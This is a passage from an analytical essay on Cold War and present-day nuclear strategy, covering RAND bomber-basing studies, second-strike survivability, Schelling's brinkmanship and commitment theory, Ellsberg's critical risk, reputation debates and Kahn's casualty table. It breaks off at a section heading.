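Fiona Cunningham found a larger gap in Green's argument. He does not dispute the claim that nuclear advantages leave the outcomes of crises unchanged, yet most of the benefits he lists depend on an adversary thinking that a better arsenal would matter in a crisis or a war.

To close that gap, the critics would have to find cases in which Soviet leaders gave something up because they feared American counterforce, or in which American leaders took a risk because they trusted it. Good tracking of submarines is not enough. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads and an American first strike destroyed 99 per cent of them. Fifty would survive. RAND estimated in 1952 that 50 bombs could halt American mobilisation for years, although those bombs were larger than most later warheads. A president who was certain that war was coming would much rather face 50 warheads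 than 5,000, but it is much harder to believe that a president would start a war, or risk one over a lesser dispute, expecting 50 to survive.

The theory's defenders would have to show either that leaders privately regarded the extra weapons as useless and bought them anyway, or that leaders held beliefs about the balance that the intelligence of the time contradicted. Green's documents make the first possibility look unlikely for the 1970s.

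Green also argues that new technology can threaten a country's retaliatory force, so the country has to keep building weapons to preserve the stalemate even if neither side believes it could win. If so, Jervis and Waltz were wrong to infer that countries that cannot win a nuclear war can stop competing. Brodie's claim that no victory would be worth the destruction still holds, provided that enough retaliatory weapons would survive an attack.

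## Can a country be sure of striking back?

In the early 1950s, nearly all the American weapons that would have had to survive a first strike were at airfields. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force responsible for long-range nuclear attack, planned to keep most of its bombers at 30 bases in the United States and move them to about 70 bases overseas if war began. It needed the overseas bases because its main bomber, the B-47, could attack targets no more than about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. Even the nearest base in the United States was about 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland.

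### Where to put the bombers

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, usually known as R-266, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared four ways of covering that distance. In wartime, the bombers could operate from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases further back, or from the United States, refueling either from tanker aircraft or during brief landings at overseas bases. The team estimated what it would cost each system to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking its bases.

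Under SAC's planned system, which relied on the close bases, the team expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, so the bombers would have had too little warning to get away. Moving the bombers to bases further back made matters worse, because those bases were still exposed to atomic attack and the planes had further to fly.

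Refuelling in the air allowed the bombers to be based at home but was expensive. Tankers could extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles at three times the original cost, and to 5,200 at ten times. A campaign that relied on tankers cost 3.2 times as much as one in which the bombers landed to refuel. The team preferred to have the bombers land at refuelling bases near Soviet territory. Each bomber would spend only two or three hours there, so an attacker would usually find the base empty.

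The preferred system's advantage also depended little on guesses about Soviet strength. If the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against SAC, the close overseas bases were the second-cheapest option. If it used 120, they became as expensive as the tankers, while the cost of the preferred system hardly changed.

But the preferred system depended on its American bases surviving an attack. The team calculated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47s based in the United States with too little warning, and less than 20 per cent with enough.

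### Protection against missiles

A ballistic missile would give almost no warning. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), a second paper from that year, estimated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers. The missiles' main weakness was that they would often miss by several miles, which was close enough to wreck a bomber in the open but not one in a strong underground shelter. Wohlstetter and Hoffman therefore proposed building such shelters for the bombers.

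How much a shelter helps follows from two formulas. Let *LR* be the lethal radius, the distance within which a warhead destroys its target. Let *CEP*, the "circular error probable", be the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. The probability that one warhead destroys the target is then

*p* = 1 − (½)^((*LR*/*CEP*)²).

If an attacker aims *k* warheads at each of *N* launchers, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others, the average number of launchers that survive is

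*N*(1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table applies these formulas to 100 separately located bombers, each attacked by four half-megaton warheads. The lethal radii come from Wohlstetter and Hoffman, as does the 3-mile error for a missile fired from 5,500 nautical miles away. The 300-yard error is closer to what American missiles achieved by the 1970s.

| Protection | Lethal radius | *p* with a 3-mile error | Survivors with a 3-mile error | Survivors with a 300-yard error |
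|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 feet | 47% | 8 | 0 |
| Moderate shelter | 3,600 feet | 2.7% | 90 | 0 |
| Extremely strong shelter | 600 feet | 0.08% | Nearly 100 | 29 |

Shelters therefore protected very well against the missiles of 1960 but much less well against those of 1980. Wohlstetter and Hoffman knew that the method depended on missiles being inaccurate, and warned that bombers could still destroy the shelters because they could drop larger weapons more precisely.

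So shelters had to be combined with enough warning for the aircraft to leave before enemy bombers arrived. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290, took this approach and recommended some fifty measures. The most expensive were shelters for bombers and tankers. Others would extend the radar network southwards, because the new Soviet Bear bomber had the range to fly around the northern radar lines and attack by way of Mexico. SAC would also move units inland from the coasts, keep more crews ready to take off, and prepare other airfields where the bombers could regroup after an attack.

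The programme would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 per cent of the nearly $70 billion the government planned to spend on SAC and its defence. RAND compared this with spending the same money on 90 more B-52 bombers and 60 more tankers. After an attack by 250 missiles and 300 bombers, the larger but unprotected force could destroy at most 8 per cent of its targets in Soviet cities if none of it had been on alert, while the protected force could destroy 85 per cent. RAND also calculated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 missiles, instead of 250, to destroy 80 per cent of SAC if SAC had shelters able to withstand 200 pounds per square inch of blast pressure.

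### Fail-safe

Bombers that rely on warning have to respond to false alarms. Radar operators might see unidentified aircraft that turned out to be harmless, and the Soviet Union could fly routine missions near the radar lines to make real attacks harder to recognise. RAND argued that if SAC waited for unambiguous evidence, its bombers would probably still be on the ground when the bombs fell. The bombers had to take off on weak evidence without starting a war if the alarm was false.

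One possibility was to send the bombers towards the Soviet Union with orders to attack unless recalled. Suppose that 300 bombers take off on a false alarm and that each has a one in a thousand chance of missing the recall because its radio fails. The chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. Over ten such alarms, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

Under the fail-safe procedure, bombers fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive an instruction to continue. A bomber whose radio fails during a false alarm therefore turns back, and in a real war the same failure rate would keep only about one bomber in a thousand from its target. SAC had adopted the procedure by 1958. Wohlstetter thought it greatly reduced the danger of accidental war but did not remove it, since a government could still misread the evidence and order the bombers to continue.

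Missiles could not be recalled after launch, which made it risky to fire them on warning alone. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Wohlstetter estimated that radar would give bases in the United States 13 to 16 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Soviet territory, and that missiles from submarines would take only about ten minutes to arrive. He quoted SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, who had told Congress that he could not see how the United States could launch missiles on radar evidence alone. Wohlstetter concluded that retaliatory forces should not depend mainly on warning and needed to be mobile, hidden, widely dispersed or extremely well sheltered.

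### Six hurdles

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter used this work to argue against the popular belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. He listed six requirements, all of which a weapon must meet to be of any use in retaliation.

To be sure of striking back, a country must first be able to operate its force through years of peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. Spreading the bombers out helps them survive, but each new base costs the defender far more than one extra missile costs the attacker. In Wohlstetter's example of a missile aimed at an unprotected squadron, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one after allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

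Next, the weapon has to survive the attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles with warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters so strong that only a direct or near-direct hit would destroy them. Each would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, because the attacker could aim 1,000 missiles at it. A kill probability of 1.4 per cent per missile is enough, since 0.986¹⁰⁰⁰ is about one in a million.

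Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. It is hard to reach submarines and airborne bombers, since an enemy can jam long-distance radio. The fourth hurdle is having enough fuel to reach the target. Most American bombers could not get that far without some use of overseas bases.

The fifth hurdle is getting past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. A country that spends heavily to clear an earlier hurdle, for example by keeping bombers in the air, can afford fewer bombers, and a small force is easier to shoot down. Similarly, missiles small enough to fit in a submarine had less room for decoys.

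The last hurdle is destroying the target, which could take about twelve times as many warheads if a city's people had good blast shelters.

The survival rates at successive hurdles multiply, so if 80 per cent of the remaining force gets past each of the six, only 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, gets past them all. An attacker can also concentrate on whichever hurdle the defender has neglected. Wohlstetter complained that many Western writers assumed an enemy stupid enough to fly straight through the American radar lines and give several hours' warning. He called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

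### How large was the danger?

The Soviet Union did not build intercontinental missiles as quickly as Wohlstetter and his colleagues had feared. R-290 tested American plans for 1961 against 250 to 500 of them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many American officials and journalists expected it to build such missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. But American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States.

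This badly weakens the claim that SAC was in danger from missiles in 1961. It weakens the case for protecting the force less, because shelters and silos take years to build and the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1970. Wohlstetter also hadn't advised answering Sputnik by matching Soviet numbers, since he cared about how many weapons would survive.

R-290 also described an attack without missiles. RAND calculated that 148 Soviet bombers, most of them an old type, could in 1956 destroy 95 per cent of the American bombers based at home before they took off. But no air force had ever attempted anything like this attack, which required the bombers to cross the American border at night, at about 1,000 feet, at many points and almost at the same moment, without anyone raising the alarm hours earlier. RAND allowed for navigation errors and breakdowns, and proposed a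 second wave in case of bad luck.

Brodie did not think any government would take such a gamble. He wrote in the 1970s that he had never accepted that the balance was delicate, because people are reluctant to take monumental risks and would need much stronger motives than Wohlstetter had described. Blackett, the physicist whose wartime work had inspired operations research, also thought that strategic bombing had made global war too dangerous to start. In a 1956 book, he suggested that the urgent question was how little the West could spend and still keep it that way.

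Wohlstetter replied that Blackett had his facts wrong. Blackett had doubted that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, but by 1958 it was publicly known to be possible. An attack was therefore easier than Blackett thought, but that doesn't show that a government would accept whatever risk remained.

Wohlstetter mainly argued that waiting may look riskier than striking. He also doubted that retaliation would mean extinction. The Soviet Union had recovered from the Second World War after losing more than 20 million people, and a few surviving American bombers might do less damage than the war had.

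His historical example was Pearl Harbor. In November 1941, American officers judged that Japan probably would not attack because the risks were too great. But R-290 reports that Japanese planners had been debating whether their chance of success was 60 or 40 per cent, and that most of them favoured the lower figure. Japan attacked anyway, which shows that a government can accept poor odds when it dislikes its alternatives. The example is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because Japan's leaders did not expect to lose their cities within hours if the attack failed.

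The missile gap was a better test, with the roles reversed. The United States had a large advantage during the Berlin and Cuban crises and did not strike. That supports Brodie, but American leaders did not face disaster if they waited, so Wohlstetter's most dangerous case did not arise.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Brodie was probably right that a Soviet surprise attack was very unlikely in the 1950s. But Wohlstetter could accept this and still recommend spending 5 per cent more to make an attack even less likely, and the extra protection would matter most in a crisis. His case for this low-cost protection is stronger than his suggestion that the United States might soon be unable to deter an attack at all.

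### Can submarines and mobile missiles still hide?

As missiles became more accurate, hiding weapons protected them better than sheltering them. The United States now has 14 submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles. Each has room for 20 missiles, typically with four or five warheads apiece, for a total of about 90 warheads.

Suppose ten submarines are at sea and an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average only one survives, but the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the enemy improves to 99 per cent per submarine, there is still almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives with about 90 warheads.

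This calculation assumes that the enemy's successes are independent. If one breakthrough revealed every submarine at once, the chance of destroying them all would be close to the chance that the breakthrough worked. New sensors and AI could therefore matter a great deal, although no one has publicly shown that they can continuously track a whole fleet of modern submarines.

The strategist Paul Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks that AI is already making mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles, much easier to track. He expects AI to combine data from satellites, drones, hacked phones and other sources. He compares this with car insurers' apps, which let an insurer work out from location and driving patterns whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

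The comparison suits a missile on a truck better than a submarine. Trucks use roads, satellites can see them, and their crews may carry phones. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so searchers depend heavily on sound, and a quiet submarine is hard to hear. AI can pick out a faint signal that human analysts would miss, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. Sensors sometimes were close enough during the Cold War, when the US Navy was good at finding noisy Soviet submarines. China's submarines are generally noisier than American ones, so they are probably less secure.

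A truck is difficult to hit even after a satellite has found it. Suppose it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys trucks within three kilometres, covering the whole area would take at least 100 warheads. With a ten-minute flight it would take at least 11. Roads and terrain reduce these numbers, and a single warhead might be enough if it could change course in flight. Continuous tracking is therefore much more dangerous when the attacker also has fast or steerable weapons.

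Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace addressed this question in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours, said they also examined whether AI could disable an enemy's command networks or improve missile defences. They told her that AI probably would not end nuclear deterrence. They warned that it could make nuclear rivalry more dangerous even if deterrence holds, by encouraging arms races and leaving leaders less time to decide.

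Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried that a country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to cripple its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. The size of the lead matters because the defender can use AI too, for example to design better decoys or choose less predictable patrol routes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also says that rivals may use new technologies to restore the balance, but that it is not yet clear how.

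Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem right about the next few years, at least for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied forces. An attacker would have to find the submarines, trucks and silos, destroy nearly all of them within minutes, and trust a plan it could never fully rehearse. Smaller arsenals have less margin. It is harder to be confident about the 2030s, because AI has progressed very quickly and a government that learned to track submarines would try to keep that secret. Wohlstetter warned against taking comfort from this kind of uncertainty, because an attacker knows its own capabilities much better than the defender does.

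Wohlstetter's third hurdle may be easier to exploit than the second. An attacker who cannot find a submarine might still stop its orders from arriving, or corrupt the information leaders use to decide. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that leaders under pressure will trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, even when the analysis is wrong. In case communications are lost, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The submarines carry these letters on patrol.

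## Why would anyone believe a suicidal threat?

A prime minister who writes one of those letters has to decide what a submarine should do when there may be no Britain left to protect. Once an attack has come, the threat of retaliation has failed, and carrying it out would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back.

The problem is worse when the attack falls on an ally, because the country making the threat is still unharmed and would risk its own destruction by retaliating. Suppose that keeping an ally is worth 10 to the United States, losing it is worth 0, and a nuclear war is worth −90. If Soviet forces overrun the ally, the United States ends up with −90 if it retaliates and 0 if it accepts the loss. Soviet leaders who compare these outcomes will expect the United States to accept the loss.

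In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) analysed all coercive threats as a pair of choices. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it. Punishing resistance usually hurts the threatener too, so most threats start out somewhat implausible.

### Giving up the choice

Thomas Schelling's first answer appeared in an economics journal. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. The essay, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost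 him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether to attack troops who have no choice but to fight. Schelling described the enemy's position with a legal term, the "last clear chance", which belongs to whichever party could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could. In a confrontation that both sides want to avoid, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last clear chance to its opponent.

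Some governments have tried to bind themselves by law. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. But a commitment works only if the opponent learns of it in time. If two bargainers each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's, neither can back down.

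The American garrison in West Berlin visibly committed the United States to defending the city. The 12,000 Allied troops there, about 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. But "bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and an American president could hardly ignore the deaths of American soldiers. The garrison was a tripwire, a force too small to defend a place but large enough to ensure that an attack on it involves the country that sent it.

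A tripwire garrison makes it believable that the United States would fight, but not that it would choose to destroy itself. If abandoning the garrison lowered the value of accepting defeat from 0 to −20, a nuclear war at −90 would still be much worse.

Opponents can also look for gaps in a commitment. Western governments had clearly promised to defend West Berlin, but their obligations towards the eastern half of the city were vague. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they chose the interpretation that did not oblige them to knock it down. Schelling compared such probing to the behaviour of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a fight.

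### Staking a reputation

Schelling thought that the United States had to defend many places mainly because its threats depended on one another. If it let the Soviet Union frighten it out of Berlin, Soviet leaders would stop believing its threats to defend other places. He applied the argument even to American territory, reasoning that a government that surrendered California could not convince anyone it would fight for Texas.

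Concern for its reputation can commit a country to fight for things it does not want. Quemoy is a small island off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept after losing the mainland. Schelling thought American officials in 1958 would have been glad to be rid of it, but they believed they could not leave under Chinese pressure without damaging the country's reputation. Chiang had made the problem worse by stationing many of his best troops there, where they would be very hard to evacuate.

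In the example, reputation further lowers the value of accepting defeat, because losing one ally now puts other alliances in doubt. But a government can stake its reputation on only so many commitments. Schelling warned that if Congress passed a solemn resolution about every small territory, the resolutions would lose their value. Deliberate retaliation is also still the worse choice unless the loss of reputation is as bad as a nuclear war.

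### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's most original answer was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. If one of two people in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat hard enough that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

He also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a nuclear war if it lands on a certain number. A government switches it on, shows its opponent that nobody can switch it off early, and says that the wheel will stop when the opponent gives in. The government never has to decide to start a war, but it has to be willing to risk one for a while.

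With the values used above, deliberately starting a nuclear war gives −90, which is never worth it. Running a 5 per cent risk that makes the opponent back down gives

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 90) = 5,

which is better than the 0 from conceding. A government that would never choose war could therefore rationally choose this risk, and an opponent has reason to believe that it would.

Schelling thought that a crisis between nuclear powers creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls. Leaders act on incomplete evidence and false alarms. A decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, or on an officer with delegated authority. Each side may misjudge what the other feels bound to do. When a government sends troops towards Berlin, neither it nor its opponent knows exactly where the confrontation will end.

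Schelling called the deliberate creation of such a risk brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, where someone roped to an opponent may fall and drag the other down, though neither chose to fall. He objected to the usual picture of a cliff edge, where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

The Berlin garrison could deter a Soviet attack even though all-out retaliation made no sense, because a fight over the city might escalate out of control, and each Soviet advance would raise that risk. Schelling compared Western forces in Europe to a series of tripwires, each with some chance of setting off a general war.

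Threatening a small risk of war is also safer if the threat fails. If a government threatens certain war and the opponent has misunderstood, or cannot stop in time, the government must fight or reveal that it was bluffing. If it threatens a one-in-twenty risk, it will probably avoid war. The threat also keeps some force, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who put numbers into a model of Schelling's theory, draw the general lesson that the possibility of error is what limits how large a threat should be.

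### Why compellence is harder

Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, introduced the word "compellence" because English had no counterpart to "deterrence" for threats that make someone act. He thought such threats were usually harder to use, and gave an example with two cars to explain why. A driver parked across a road only has to stay there. To force him to move, a second driver has to come at him too fast to stop, while still leaving him time to get out of the way.

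A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for its opponent to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the state making it often has to start the punishment and continue until the opponent complies. It must therefore be able to endure the harm to itself for as long as compliance takes, which is one reason to use a moderate risk of disaster instead of a certain one.

The demand is also usually less clear. "Stay where you are" needs little explanation, but "go back" does not specify how far. Someone who retreats a mile also needs to believe that he will not be told to retreat another.

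Complying with a threat that demands action is also more humiliating than complying with one that forbids it. Soviet leaders could always say they had never intended to invade Western Europe, but they could not pretend they had been about to remove their missiles from Cuba anyway. A threat can therefore strengthen resistance if complying with it would look like surrender.

Anne-Marie Slaughter applies the distinction to the South China Sea in her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's book. The United States sends warships through waters around artificial islands China has built. The patrols may deter China from firing on American ships, but they come with no deadline and give China no reason to stop building. She thinks only something like a blockade would be likely to compel China to stop.

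*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, suggests using promises for compellence and threats for deterrence. Whoever makes a threat loses something if it fails, while whoever makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. A promised reward also makes it easier for the other side to present compliance at home as a bargain, though it may encourage others to misbehave in the hope of being rewarded for stopping.

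### A contest in risk-taking

How much risk will each side accept before it gives in? Let *r* be the chance that standing firm leads to war. Assume that if war does not come, the opponent backs down. Standing firm is then better than conceding when

(1 − *r*) × win + *r* × war > concede,

which rearranges to

*r* < (win − concede) / (win − war).

The right-hand side is what Ellsberg called the critical risk, the probability at which a player is indifferent between its two choices. With values of 10 for winning, 0 for conceding and −90 for war, the critical risk is 10/100, or 10 per cent. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the same idea to a different decision, whether to strike first when fearing an attack. The 50 per cent threshold in Vick's example of retaliation is also a critical risk.

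The formula shows why the side with the more destructive arsenal does not necessarily win a crisis. If a government values conceding at −20 instead of 0, perhaps because it would lose its own territory, its critical risk rises to 30 per cent. It can outlast an opponent with a critical risk of 10 per cent, even though war would be equally terrible for both. Jervis and Waltz's claim that crises between nuclear powers favour the side that cares more about what is at stake rests on this reasoning.

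But if both sides knew these numbers, there would be no contest, because the side that would accept only 10 per cent would expect to give in eventually and would do better to do so at once. Robert Powell, a political scientist, worked this out in game models in the late 1980s and in his book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In these models, the sides take turns to back down or escalate, and escalating raises the chance of a disaster that neither side chose. The less resolute side does not escalate if each knows the other's resolve. If they are unsure, both may escalate in the hope that the other will give in, and the more resolute side does not always win.

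A single step shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose that escalating once more carries a 2 per cent risk of war. If war does not follow, the opponent gives in with probability *y*, and otherwise the government that escalated concedes. Escalating is worth

(0.98 × *y* × 10) − (0.02 × 90),

which is positive when *y* is more than about 18 per cent. A government that is certain the opponent will hold out should concede now. One that sees a one in four chance that the opponent will give in should take the step.

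The opponent may be reasoning the same way. Because both sides have already survived the earlier risks, each new decision concerns only the next 2 per cent. Over eight such steps, the total risk is about 15 per cent, more than either side would have accepted all at once if its critical risk was 10 per cent.

Powell's models show that two governments can come close to a war that neither wants without either being irrational. They also show why bluffing is attractive, since a government gains if its opponent overestimates its resolve. The models do not establish where the risk comes from or how large it is in a real crisis.

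### Does it help to seem mad?

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he forfeits if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. His example of the last was Hitler, who he thought really was irrational. According to *Decision Theory*, a list of his writings, the lecture series included one called "The Political Uses of Madness".

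Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, seems to have tried this in 1959. According to Schelling, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to Berlin, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". Schelling accepted that such displays could work but did not want the United States to rely on them. He thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defence should be able to buy something less dependent on its president's temper.

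According to a 1978 memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, and called this his "Madman Theory." In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent nuclear-armed bombers on patrol, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into putting pressure on North Vietnam. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found no sign that the alert changed Soviet policy on Vietnam.

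One failure is not conclusive, but broader studies are also discouraging. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. She found that such a reputation weakened general deterrence. In crises, it was sometimes harmful and helped only under certain conditions. In survey experiments published in 2023, Joshua Schwartz found that it brought limited advantages against foreign opponents but major political damage at home.

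One reason may be that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more believable but his promises less so. Suppose an opponent with a critical risk of 10 per cent sees a 10 per cent chance that the madman will start a war even if it concedes. Conceding is then worth −9 instead of 0, and the opponent's critical risk rises to 19 per cent. Acting mad works only if it increases the opponent's fear of resisting by more than it reduces the safety of conceding.

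### Can leaders create a risk they do not control?

Schelling's theory requires a risk outside the leaders' control, since otherwise the opponent can assume that they will stop in time. It also requires that leaders can raise or lower that risk and that the opponent notices. These requirements are in tension because being able to adjust the risk gives leaders some control over it.

The 1969 alert created a real risk but did less to make the Soviets aware of it. Sagan and Suri argue that the White House did not fully control how the military carried out the alert, which made it more dangerous than Nixon intended. But a danger puts no pressure on an opponent who doesn't know about it. Nixon could have made the risk more obvious, but only by alarming his own public and giving Soviet commanders more reason to raise their own alert.

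In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott ask where chance comes in if using nuclear weapons is a leader's conscious choice. They argue that it comes from psychology, because leaders differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions, and nobody can be sure how an opponent will react under strain. This is a more convincing source of uncertainty than a roulette wheel, but a leader cannot set the risk at 5 per cent and may not even know how he would react himself.

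In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examine more than 200 explicit compellent threats and conclude that nuclear states were not manipulating risk as the strategists of the 1960s expected. This counts against brinkmanship as a description of what governments usually do. It is weaker evidence about the gravest crises, which are rare. Dixit and colleagues' model suggests that the Cuban missile crisis came very close to the brink.

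Russia's war in Ukraine shows that words alone may add little to a nuclear threat's credibility. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, cites a 257-page index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses up to June 2023. He writes that when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson in the autumn of 2022, nuclear risk became more prominent than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Russian officials had already been making threats for months, but the situation on the battlefield had changed and gave Russia a stronger motive to act on them. This fits Schelling's view that a government has to put itself in a dangerous position rather than just announce one, though Russia had not chosen to be losing.

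### Do opponents remember who backed down?

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press tested Schelling's argument about reputation. If Schelling was right, opponents should doubt the next threat from a leader who failed to carry out the last one. Press read records of officials' private discussions to see how German officials viewed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials viewed the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

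Press's most striking case is the Berlin crises. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to new arrangements for the city. He let the deadline pass, then made a similar demand in 1961 and dropped that deadline too. Press found that Western officials still took Khrushchev's threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. By Schelling's reasoning, they should have taken them less seriously. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and largely ignore whether the opponent carried out earlier threats.

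Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press and other sceptics had focused on crises, when reputation may matter most before a crisis starts, by discouraging challenges. A government impressed by its rival's record never begins the crisis, so the archives mostly hold the deliberations of governments that were not impressed. This is a selection effect, a bias caused by observing cases that are not a random sample. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistics on international disputes show that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

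Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo avoided the problem by running an experiment, published in 2021. They asked Americans which of two countries in an imaginary dispute was more likely to stand firm, and varied the countries' features at random. Respondents gave weight to past behaviour, but also to military power, the stakes and current signals such as moving troops. Because the respondents were not leaders facing a nuclear war, the experiment shows only that people make such inferences naturally.

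The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A record of backing down probably invites some challenges, but once a grave crisis begins, leaders seem to look mostly at power and interests. Reputation is therefore a weaker reason to fight for a place like Quemoy than Schelling supposed, and the soldiers in Berlin mattered more than speeches about them.

Press also noticed that the same American officials who paid little attention to Khrushchev's broken deadlines worried intensely about what a retreat would do to their own credibility. If their opponents knew this, American threats were more believable than Press's account of reputation suggests, because the officials might have fought to protect a reputation that hardly mattered.

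## Can a nuclear war be kept limited?

A government that makes nuclear threats may one day have to decide whether to carry them out. Herman Kahn thought the government should plan beforehand how to fight the resulting war and how to end it. Many people found this repellent. Reviewing Kahn's first book in Scientific American, James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder".

### Kahn's table of the dead

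*On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of lectures Kahn gave at Princeton in 1959 and sold 30,000 copies. It mainly argued that nuclear wars could have very different outcomes. A table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States" paired numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover.

| Dead | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million | 160 million |
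|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to recover | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

If shelters and evacuation plans cut the dead from 80 million to 20 million, the country would also recover 40 years sooner, by Kahn's figures. Kahn thought the belief that every nuclear war ends in annihilation was not only false but dangerous, because people who held it would have no reason to pay for shelters.

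The recovery times are the weakest part of the table. Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of the largest metropolitan areas and a "B country" of everything else, and argued that B could rebuild A in about ten years. He noted that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt it in six years. But Soviet factories beyond the Urals kept working throughout the war, and no fallout landed on Soviet farms. Kahn also did not know that soot from burning cities might affect the climate, a possibility scientists began to study only in the 1980s.

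Even a "limited" attack would kill people on a scale unprecedented in American experience, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Senate. That is consistent with Kahn's table, since two million dead would be more than the number of Americans killed in any war.

### Three kinds of deterrence and a doomsday machine

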